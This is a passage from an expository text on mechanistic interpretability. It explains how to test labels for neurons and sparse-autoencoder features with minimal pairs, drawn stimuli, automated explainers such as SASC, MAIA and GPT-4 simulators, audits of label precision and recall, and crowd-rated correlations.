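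If the optimized image contains a theme that the photographs lack, the corpus may be too narrow. A unit whose optimized images show cats, foxes and cars would look like an animal detector if the corpus contained only pet photographs. Testing the unit on photographs of cars from a second corpus would show whether they excite it too.

Top-activating examples and optimized images can agree and still show only what excites the unit most. For the ResNet-50 unit that responds to snow at high activations and to dogs at lower ones, an optimized image might well show snow, as the top examples do. A researcher could then become more confident in the label "snow" without learning that the unit also responds to dogs.

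## Testing the label with constructed inputs and edits

A label written from top examples describes inputs already seen, so a researcher tests it by using it to predict what the unit will do on new ones. Inputs that match the label should activate the unit, and inputs that lack only the property named in the label should not.

A test input should differ from the top examples only in the named property. A random sentence usually lacks that property, but it also lacks almost everything else the top examples share, so we learn little when the unit stays inactive on it. Automatic checks often use random text anyway. The pipeline in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), for example, tests each label on held-out activating samples and random negatives. The label "ships in port" would pass such a check even if the unit responded only to the word "dock", because random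 sentences rarely mention ships or docks.

### Four sentences about a ferry

The invented unit from the first section had top examples about ships, all containing the string "dock". To find out which of the two drives the unit, a researcher can write minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one property and are otherwise as alike as possible. Testing two properties takes four sentences, shown here with their (invented) activations:

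| | With "dock" | Without "dock" |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | The ferry docked at noon. **9.2** | The ferry moored at noon. **0.4** |
| No ship | The lorry docked at noon. **7.9** | The lorry parked at noon. **0.1** |

Replacing "docked" lowers the activation by 8.8 for the ferry and 7.8 for the lorry, an average of 8.3. Replacing the ferry with a lorry lowers it by 1.3 with "docked" and 0.3 without it, an average of 0.8. The label "ships in port" therefore fails, because a moored ferry barely activates the unit and a docked lorry activates it strongly. Ships do raise the activation slightly, which may be why they came top of the list.

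Four sentences aren't enough, because "moored" is rarer than "docked" as well as spelled differently, and the network may split it into more tokens. The researcher should repeat the test with "berthed", "landed" and "arrived", and with sentences that have a different structure.

Deleting "docked" from "The ferry docked at noon" shows whether the unit needs the word, but it leaves "The ferry at noon", which is hardly a sentence. Inserting a word into unrelated text shows whether the word is enough to activate the unit. "He boiled some rice and dock" reads more naturally than "dock He boiled some rice", since dock is also an edible weed. A paraphrase such as "At midday the boat tied up at the quay" keeps the meaning but changes most of the words, so a unit that detects ships in port should still activate. If it doesn't, the paraphrase alone won't show which of the missing words mattered.

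Controlled stimuli are a series of inputs in which the researcher varies one property in known steps and holds the rest fixed. With text, the researcher could put 50 nouns into "The ___ docked at noon".

### Removing the first or last word

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested a large number of neurons by deleting words from the input. Their language model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They fed it every prefix of every sentence in its training data ("I love dogs" became "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and recorded each neuron's activation at the end of each prefix.

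Graduate students read the 25 prefixes that most activated each of 160 neurons, ten per layer. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as prefixes ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more were semantic, such as passages about television shows.

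Geva and colleagues required a pattern to appear in at least three of the 25 prefixes, which they considered unlikely to happen by chance. It is unlikely for a rare word like "substitutes", but not for broad topics. If each of the 20 themes imagined earlier appeared in 5% of sentences, 93% of random sets of 25 sentences would include at least one theme three or more times. The semantic patterns therefore needed a further test.

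For 1,600 neurons, Geva and colleagues removed the first token, the last token or a random one from each of the top 50 prefixes and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, though it had less effect in the upper layers. This fits the students' interpretation, since a neuron that responds to a topic should still activate when one word is removed.

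The result supports a claim about layers more than any one label. If a neuron labelled "TV shows" stays active without the last word, that word isn't the cause, but anything else spread through the passage could be, such as its writing style. To test the label, one would change the television series to a novel or a radio play and leave the rest alone. Deleting the last word also changes where the activation is measured. When "he came off the substitutes" loses its last word, the activation is measured at "the", where many neurons may behave differently whatever the missing word was. Foote and colleagues' trimming method avoids this by always keeping the token with the peak activation.

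### Drawing curves

In images, a researcher can vary a property smoothly. Neuroscientists often test real neurons on simple stimuli because they can vary them this way and measure how the response rises and falls around its peak, as Wang and Ponce (2022) explain in *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) did the same for ten channels in an early layer of Inception-V1, and studied one of them, 3b:379, in most detail.

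Many of the photographs that most strongly activate this channel show clocks, so someone reading only the top examples might label it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of varying orientation and radius. Although the drawings contained no clocks, some raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The activation depended on the curve's orientation, much less on its radius, and hardly at all on colour or brightness. Each of the ten channels responded most strongly to a different orientation, and together these orientations covered nearly the full circle.

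The channel also responded somewhat to straight edges, so a better label might have been "any shape with the right orientation". To test this, the researchers drew angles, which have orientation but no curvature. The channel responded when either side of an angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly to the angle that looked most like the curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in steps, the strongest activation rose at every step. "Curve" is therefore the better label, although straight lines contribute to the response.

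Cammarata and colleagues separate several claims contained in the statement that a unit detects curves: that curves cause the activation, rather than something that accompanies them; that many kinds of curve do so; and that the unit has no other important function. Drawings cannot establish the last claim, because nobody can draw every alternative. To check it, Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing their activations. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total when the photographs were weighted by their contribution to the channel's average output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found faint curves in many of the photographs when they visualized what had driven the channel. They may be right, but someone already looking for curves will find them easily in such pictures.

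Barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so a single failed pair may be a fluke. Researchers also draw only what they have already thought of. A channel in the next layer looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

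A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), used findings from the network's weights to build curve-detecting neurons by hand. Given the same drawings, these neurons responded in approximately the same way as the trained ones.

### Tests that a program writes

Writing minimal pairs for thousands of units by hand would take far too long. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, automated both the label and its test in a method called SASC. It runs every three-word sequence in a corpus through the unit and gives GPT-3 a random 30 of the top 50. GPT-3 proposes five labels. For each label it then writes ten sentences that match and ten that don't, and SASC keeps the label with the highest score:

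$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean activation on matching text} - \text{mean activation on unrelated text}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation on the corpus.

For the dock unit, suppose $\sigma = 2$ and unrelated text gives zero. If four of the ten sentences written for "ships in port" contain "dock" and have activations of 8, while the other six have activations of 0.4, that label scores about 1.7. The label "the word *dock*" scores about 4 because every sentence written for it contains the word. SASC would choose this correct label, but only if GPT-3 had proposed it. Otherwise, the wrong label's score of 1.7 would look fairly good.

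To measure how often the method works, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial units with known meanings, such as "related to math".

| Condition | Correct label with SASC | Correct label without the test step |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus related to the unit's meaning | 88% | 75% |
| Corpus chosen at random from the other units' texts | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the unit's activations | 68% | 46% |

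The test step helps in all three conditions, but it can't make up for an unsuitable corpus. Real units are probably harder to label, because the units tested here each had a meaning that fits in a short phrase. Singh and colleagues also compared SASC's labels with human ones for parts of BERT, and SASC's scored higher 61% of the time. That comparison favours SASC, because it chose its labels to maximize the same score.

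*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that uses GPT-4V to plan experiments on units that respond to images. MAIA usually starts with the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most. It can then generate images from a description, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation on the results. In one experiment it compared a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child, and in another it added antelope horns to a horse. To reduce confirmation bias, it can also have a new instance of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, describe what a set of images has in common.

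Rott Shaham and colleagues scored labels in a way worth copying. Each unit had up to three labels, from MAIA, the older method MILAN and human experts. For each label, a language model wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the unit and seven of images that should not, making a pool of 42 when there were three labels. Another copy of the model then chose the seven descriptions in the pool that best matched each label and the seven that matched it least. Pooling can expose a label that is only half right. If a unit responds to trains and dogs, the label "trains" might look perfect on its own test images. But if another label mentions dogs, the pool also contains images of dogs, which may be among those chosen as the worst matches for "trains" even though they activate the unit.

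MAIA's labels beat MILAN's on all three networks and were often as good as the experts'. They did less well in the crowd study that favoured linear explanations, in which Oikarinen and colleagues compared people's judgements with the unit's activation over all photographs, not just those that activated it most. MAIA's average correlation was 0.12, lower than that of CLIP-Dissect, a much simpler method (0.16), and one-concept linear explanations (0.19). Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to labels that are too specific to cover weaker activations and to quality that varies from unit to unit. The two results are compatible, because a label can describe inputs that strongly activate a unit without accurately describing how the unit responds to other inputs.

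MAIA still needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples, according to its paper. Later systems have tried to fix part of this. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tests its conclusion on new synthetic images and runs more experiments if the scores don't fit. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar test to models of monkey neurons, and bases its labels on both the images that most excite a neuron and those that most suppress it. Small samples are harder to fix. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent, and the instructions for smaller models recommend one to three descriptions or edits per experiment and end the work after 25 rounds.

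### The search for reasoning features

Some labels name something much less visible than a curve or a word, such as reasoning. To find SAE features that represent reasoning, several research groups have compared worked solutions with ordinary text and picked the features whose activations differ most. But worked solutions also contain many phrases like "wait" and "first, I need to", so a feature that detects only those phrases would be picked too.

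In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) required a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning, inactive on other text that only sounds like reasoning, and stable across paraphrases of the reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect a sparsity penalty to keep a fixed cue and remove most of the other information about reasoning. Suppose the activation vector for reasoning text is $h = a v_1 + b g$, where $v_1$ is a fixed cue such as "wait" and $g$ represents everything else about the reasoning, spread evenly over many other directions. In their simplified setting, a penalty of weight $\lambda$ shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. With $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.7. The coefficients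 of the other directions are typically about 0.1, below the threshold of 0.3, so nearly all of them become zero. Ma and colleagues offer this as motivation, not proof. The argument assumes that reasoning is spread over many directions, and if a single direction represented it, the same penalty would keep that direction.

The experiments cover six language models and 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, set of reasoning texts and rule for ranking features. The reasoning came from 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, called s1K, or from a set of about 6,000 general questions. The ordinary text came from the Pile. Ma and colleagues cut all texts to 64 tokens, scored each by a feature's maximum activation, and kept the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. (In one configuration only 78 features qualified.)

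They then took the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them, or adding a three-token phrase. For each way, they compared 500 edited texts with 500 unedited ones using Cohen's $d$, the difference in mean activation divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

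$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The largest of the eight values determined the feature's class. The last column below converts $d$ into the chance that a random edited text activates the feature more than a random unedited one. The conversion assumes bell-shaped distributions, so it is only a rough guide.

| Class | Cohen's $d$ | Significance | Chance that the edited text is higher |
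|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | $p < 0.01$ | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | $p < 0.01$ | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | $p < 0.05$ | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | – | below 56% |

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of features fell into one of the three token-driven classes. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%.

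Up to 20 features classed as context-dependent were drawn at random from each configuration for a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro received each feature's top tokens and some strongly activating examples, and guessed what the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that fit the guess but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning that had activated the feature most. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early after three successes of each kind.

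A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature above a threshold, set at half the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below a tenth of that threshold. For a feature with a maximum of 600, the text without reasoning had to exceed 300 and the paraphrase had to stay under 30. Gemini then judged from all the evidence whether the feature was genuine or a confound, meaning that it responds to something that merely accompanies reasoning.

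None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed. The table shows the totals and the full results for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on the mathematics problems.

| | Layer 22, mathematics | All 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 23 | 614 |
| Partially token-driven | 6 | 167 |
| Weakly token-driven | 16 | 255 |
| Context-dependent | 55 | 364 |
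| Tested with counterexamples | 20 | 248 |
| Judged genuine | 0 | 0 |
| Judged confounds with high confidence | 18 | 236 |

(The totals count some features twice, because the two sets of reasoning texts selected some of the same ones.)

The counterexamples can be strong evidence against a label. One feature was active on plans for answering questions about AI, but also on "First, I need to remove the core of the apple." Another reached about the same activation, 677, on someone wiping a table as on someone dividing nine cookies among three friends. When Gemini rewrote the cookie problem without "First, I need to" but kept the division, the feature was no longer active. Ten top examples of worked arithmetic would not have revealed that the feature depended on this phrase.

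### Whether the test is too hard

The "45% to 90%" range makes the insertion results look stronger than they are, because it includes features that respond only weakly. Requiring at least a medium effect lowers the range to 29% to 75%. In the configuration shown above, insertion raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. But the medians are 69 with inserted tokens and 144 for reasoning, so a few very active features probably account for much of the match in averages. Taking the best of eight methods is less of a concern, because with 500 texts in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2 even in eight attempts.

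It is also debatable whether a reasoning feature should be unaffected by words like "wait". A model that processes text from left to right has no access to what comes next, and such words are good evidence that reasoning will follow. Three disconnected tokens at the start of a web page are also unlike almost anything in the model's training data. Ma and colleagues accept that language and reasoning are not opposites. Inserting the tokens shows that they raise the activation, but the feature may also respond to other things.

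The counterexamples raise a similar problem, because Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind and needed only three successes. Suppose a label were right 90% of the time even on texts written to break it. Fifty attempts at one kind would still produce at least three failures with probability 89%, and both kinds would reach three with probability 79%, so even a label that accurate would usually fail the test.

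Most features failed much sooner, however. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 115 needed at most two. With ten attempts of each kind, the same 90% label would fail three times in each direction in only about one search in 200. So the high failure rates are real for most of these features, as long as the counterexamples are valid.

Some of the counterexamples aren't clearly valid. Among the texts that supposedly contain no reasoning, one person works out whether the car tyres need air and where to find the right pressure, and another looks for pre-drilled holes to decide which board is the bottom of a bookshelf. Both could fairly count as practical reasoning. Some of the paraphrases drop the deliberation and keep only the conclusion. For example, "I thought about the areas where I've been seeing the most buzz" becomes a flat statement that generative AI is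 advancing quickly, and a feature that tracked deliberation should not activate on that. Other texts are strange. One has asterisks around many of its words and mentions a garden whose stone path is "described as geometric". The apple and cookie examples have none of these problems, but the same model wrote the guess, the counterexamples and the verdict. A second judge could have separated the valid counterexamples from the invalid ones.

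The study most needs a positive control, which would put a feature whose meaning is well established, such as one that detects French, through the same ten rounds. The result would be much stronger if that feature passed, but the verdicts on reasoning features would mean little if it failed too. Singh and colleagues did something like this with their 54 artificial units.

Ma and colleagues also added three of the features to the model's activations at twice their maximum strength. Accuracy on a science test fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, although they call the changes minimal in the abstract. Adding a feature at that strength may simply disrupt the model, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the features detect.

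Their conclusion is narrower than the title might suggest. It covers only single features selected by contrast. One feature might still mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or many features might represent reasoning together. The 64-token limit narrows the conclusion further, since a feature for noticing an error and going back might need much more text. Within those limits, they make a good case that a large difference in a feature's activation between reasoning and ordinary text is poor evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

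### How many counterexamples should sink a label

Whether a counterexample refutes a label depends on what the label claims. One clear counterexample, such as the apple, refutes "this unit fires only on reasoning". Most people who write labels mean something looser, that the unit usually fires on such text and rarely on anything else. That is a claim about rates, so a collection of successful attacks can't refute it unless we know how many attacks failed.

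To estimate a rate, the researcher should write the near misses before measuring any activations, and report all of them. Twenty is a practical number. If five or more activate the unit above half its maximum, the failure rate on such texts is very probably above 10%, and the label needs to change. If none do, the rate could still be as high as 14%, so the label has passed the test but isn't proved. The same reasoning applies to paraphrases that should activate the unit but don't, provided someone who hasn't seen the activations confirms that they keep the named property.

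Counterexamples to a label should count for more when they resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. Failures found in a real corpus are the strongest evidence, followed by failures on fluent text that someone might plausibly write. Failures caused by inserting stray tokens into a web page are the weakest, and on their own they should be a reason to consider another label rather than to reject the existing one.

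How much a counterexample matters also depends on how often texts like it occur. Suppose 1% of the texts in some application contain reasoning, and a feature fires on 90% of them. Another 5% describe everyday plans, and the feature fires on half of those. Reasoning then accounts for only 0.9 of every 3.4 activations, a precision of 26%. If everyday plans were 0.1% of the texts, the precision would be 95%, and the same counterexamples would hardly matter to someone monitoring that application, though they would still matter to someone who wants to know what the feature represents.

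When a label fails a test, the results usually suggest a better one, which then needs its own test. If the apple feature detects the phrase "First, I need to", it should activate on a shopping list that begins that way but not on a proof that begins "We must start by". Gemini's guesses about the 248 features also need to be tested on texts that weren't used to form them.

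## When a language model reads the examples and writes the label

A person can label a few hundred units from their top examples, but an SAE can have millions of features, so researchers often have a language model read the examples and write the labels. This makes labels quicker to produce, but it doesn't fix problems with the corpus, the snippets or the choice of the strongest activations. It also leaves far more labels to check than anyone can read.

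### One model writes the label and another tries to use it

Bills and colleagues set the pattern for language networks in May 2023, when they labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

1. GPT-2 XL reads a large corpus, and the software records each neuron's activation at every token.
2. GPT-4 receives the excerpts that activate a neuron most, with the activations, and writes a short label.
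3. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives only the label and some test excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token.
4. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$ and $s_t$ is the predicted one, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}.$$

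It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is how it would work for the invented dock unit, with made-up predictions for two labels:

| | The | ferry | docked | at | noon | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9.2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "ships in port" | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Predicted from "the word *dock*" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

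The wrong label scores quite well because it leads the simulator to predict activation on the right word as well as a wrong one. Adding texts on which the real and predicted activations are all zero raises its score further, towards 0.8.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, in which they replaced the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and measured how much the output changed. This test takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

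Most labels scored poorly, and scores were lower in later layers. OpenAI reports that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. It takes such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". GPT-4's labels were also worse than those people wrote.

Bills and colleagues then looked for directions that were easier to label. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to better fit the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. In one layer, the directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the procedure fits each direction to its label, the high score shows that the layer contains directions that match simple labels, but not that the network uses them.

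### An error that random texts rarely catch

Neurons activate so rarely that a random sample of texts may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore scored each label on ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a wrong label can get a perfect score this way. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the label leads to correct predictions on them. Only a text containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

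$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005.$$

The test therefore misses the error 99.5% of the time. With a hundred random texts, the chance that at least one contains "2001" is about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 texts.

Even if "2001" appears, the score may hardly change. Suppose each of the ten texts has 64 tokens, "2000" appears once in each top text, and "2001" appears once in a random one. If activations and predictions are all 0 or 1, the correlation is still 0.91.

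Starting from the label works much better. If half the test sentences contain "2000" and half contain "2001", the neuron stays inactive on half of them, which makes the error obvious.

### What an audit of the best labels found

Huang and colleagues tested real labels this way, drawing 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, the share of inputs matching the label that activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, the share of activating inputs that match the label, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

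Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The mean F1 score, which combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These labels still contain information, since pairing them with random neurons gave a mean F1 of 0.00. The audit is also harsh in counting any activation above zero, because a label that correctly describes a neuron's strong responses loses recall for every weak one it leaves out.

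F1 had a correlation of only −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score. But all 300 labels came from a narrow range at the top of that score, where they would be hard to rank even with a good measure. The result shows that the score can't identify the most accurate labels among the highest-scoring ones, though a label scoring 0.9 may still be better than one scoring 0.1.

Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the labels in the dataset contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover just pizza toppings or all Italian food, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing these descriptions. That would remove the ambiguity, but a short program probably couldn't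 recognize something like sarcasm.

### Whether the labelled neurons do what the label suggests

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the labelled neurons to process the concept in the label. They used an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input while setting a neuron to the value it had on another input.

For example, the researchers give GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't control the year in this task.

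They tried this with labels about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which cover about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task they replaced a growing share of a layer's neurons. They chose the neurons by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept, by how selectively the neurons activated on the relevant words, or at random.

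On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones, though neurons chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect, and in the first layer the top 20% accounted for 80% of the total. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

The failure of single neurons doesn't count against the labels, because the effect may depend on many neurons together. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against them, because some groups clearly mattered and could be found from their activations but not from the labels. Choosing by activation had an advantage, though, because it used activations on the test inputs.

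### Which examples the labelling model should see

One remedy is to show the labelling model other examples besides the strongest ones. Paulo and colleagues gave 40 snippets for each SAE feature to Llama 3.1 70B and compared three ways of choosing the snippets.

| Snippets shown | Typical label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest | Short and specific | Misses much of what activates the feature |
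| Random, from all that activate the feature | Covers more kinds of input | Sometimes describes the strongest examples less well |
| Equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range | Broad | Sometimes too broad to mean much |

In the invented corpus, the three strongest sentences suggest "ships in port". Adding the sentence about the boss who docked someone's pay would point to the word "dock". But if the yacht sentence, with its activation of 0.5, counts as much as the others, a labelling model may choose a theme that covers boats, wages and docks, such as "work and transport".

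Paulo and colleagues tested the labels of more than 500 features on 100 activating snippets, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. Labels written from the strongest examples excluded more of the inactive snippets but matched fewer of the weakly activating ones. On average they scored lower than the other two kinds of label, which had very similar scores. A test that used only strong activations would have hidden this difference, because it would have tested the labels from top examples only on the inputs they describe best.

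Choosing different examples seems to matter more than using a better model. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't score much higher than Llama's, and both scored similarly to a human's. Asking Llama to reason step by step didn't significantly improve its labels either.

### Replacing the simulator with simpler questions

Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of time and compute. Paulo and colleagues ask a model yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, the model reads the label and some snippets, and decides which snippets activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are highlighted, and the model decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

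Scoring a label on both fuzzing and detection can reveal what kind of mistake it makes. For example, the invented unit that fires on "it" in contracts might be labeled "the pronoun *it*". This label does very well on fuzzing, because the correct highlights are all on "it", but worse on detection, because many inactive snippets also contain "it".

But detection can still overrate a label. Suppose 30% of inactive snippets contain "it". With 100 active and 100 inactive snippets, the label is right for all the active ones and 70 of the inactive ones, so its accuracy is 85%. In a real corpus, the unit might be active in only one snippet in 10,000, while about 3,000 contain "it", so the label's precision would be about 0.03%. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive examples needs work. For this unit, snippets that contain "it" outside contracts would be a much better test than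 random ones.

With Llama 70B, scoring 100,000 features on 100 snippets each costs an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 features, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the raters judged how well a label described a particular text, so they could still rate an overly broad label highly. A high fuzzing score also can't establish that a feature reflects anything learned, since labels on random networks pass similar tests.

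### Why checking the top examples can't reject "animal"

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show what different scores miss. A unit responds to pets, and the corpus has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three. IoU is the overlap score from the airplane example, but here it counts pictures instead of areas.

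| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who checks only whether the label fits the top examples is measuring recall. "Animal" fits all three active pictures, so it ties with "pet", and looking at more top examples wouldn't separate them. Precision has the opposite weakness and can't reject "dog" or "cat". (The score that Zhou and colleagues called precision, the share of a unit's top images that fit the theme, is recall in this terminology.)

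The paper tests the scoring methods themselves in two ways. One removes half the correct concept labels from the data, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other adds incorrect labels, to imitate a description that is too broad. A good scoring method should give a lower score in both cases.

Of the 18 measures the paper tests, only five pass: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Bills's correlation passes when it is calculated over all inputs but fails when it is calculated over a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, for the reason the "2001" example shows.

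Another common measure, the difference in mean activation between inputs that have the concept and inputs that don't, also fails to detect labels that are too narrow. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 100 images of pets and zero on 99,900 other images. The difference is 10. If we remove the label from half the pets, the mean for the labelled images is still 10, and the mean for the rest rises only to 0.005. The score falls by just 0.05%, although the label now misses half of what the unit detects. SASC and MAIA both use similar measures, so a high score from either is poor evidence that a label is broad enough.

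Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, because a correlation over all inputs still depends on which inputs are in the corpus and on who decides whether they fit the label.

### Asking people about the whole range

To calculate that correlation for one label, people would have to judge every image in the corpus. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and three raters, this would cost about $600. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by choosing the images carefully and combining the ratings better.

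A random sample would waste most of the money. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 contains none of them about 84% of the time. The researchers use the image-and-text model SigLIP to guess which images contain the concept, and choose an image more often when the guess and the unit's activation suggest that it will affect the correlation. They correct for this by weighting the images, so one that is ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts for a tenth as much. This method reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

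The raters also make mistakes, about 23% of the time on the platform the researchers used. With a rare concept, false alarms can easily outnumber correct answers, so a majority vote isn't good enough. The researchers instead calculate the probability that the concept is present. Suppose it appears in 5% of images. If all three raters report it, the probability is

$$\frac{0.77^3 \times 0.05}{0.77^3 \times 0.05 + 0.23^3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.66.$$

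If only two of the three report the concept, the probability that it is present is 0.15, although a majority vote would count it as present. The calculation can also start from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of a fixed 5%.

Together, these methods cut the cost of a study with 1,000 labels to $2,160. Reaching the same accuracy with random images and majority votes would cost about $90,000. The 2025 preprint by Oikarinen and colleagues reported a drop from $108,000 to $720, but those figures assumed that raters were wrong only 13% of the time. The final study used 180 images per label instead of 90, and three raters instead of two. According to Oikarinen's supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, the correlation for a single label still has an expected error of 20% to 25%, so the study is better at comparing methods than at judging one unit.

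The table ranks methods for labelling image units. The automatic scores use SigLIP to judge which images fit the label. The crowd scores come from the preprint and average the results for both networks.

| Method | Where the label comes from | ResNet-50, automatic | Vision transformer, automatic | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation with one concept | A fit to the whole activation range | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.195 |
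| CLIP-Dissect | Matching activations to concepts with an image-and-text model | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | Experiments planned by a language model | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | ImageNet classes and groups of classes | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models describing the top images | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| Network Dissection | Concepts outlined by people | 0.124 | 0.034 | – |
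| MILAN | A small model describing the top images | 0.092 | 0.019 | – |

Linear explanations come first in every column, and the final crowd study confirmed their lead. Oikarinen and Weng developed the top two methods, but the lead doesn't depend on SigLIP's predictions of the raters' answers, since linear explanations also came first when the preprint used a fixed probability. The order of the other methods is less stable. Describe-and-Dissect, for instance, came second for ResNet-50 with the fixed probability and last for the vision transformer.

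The researchers think that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which focus on strong activations, might do better on SAE features. MAIA was also expensive. Labeling 100 ResNet-50 units cost $65, including some repeated runs, whereas Paulo and colleagues estimate a cost of $200 to label a million SAE features.

None of the labels is very accurate. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation.

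### Giving a unit several labels

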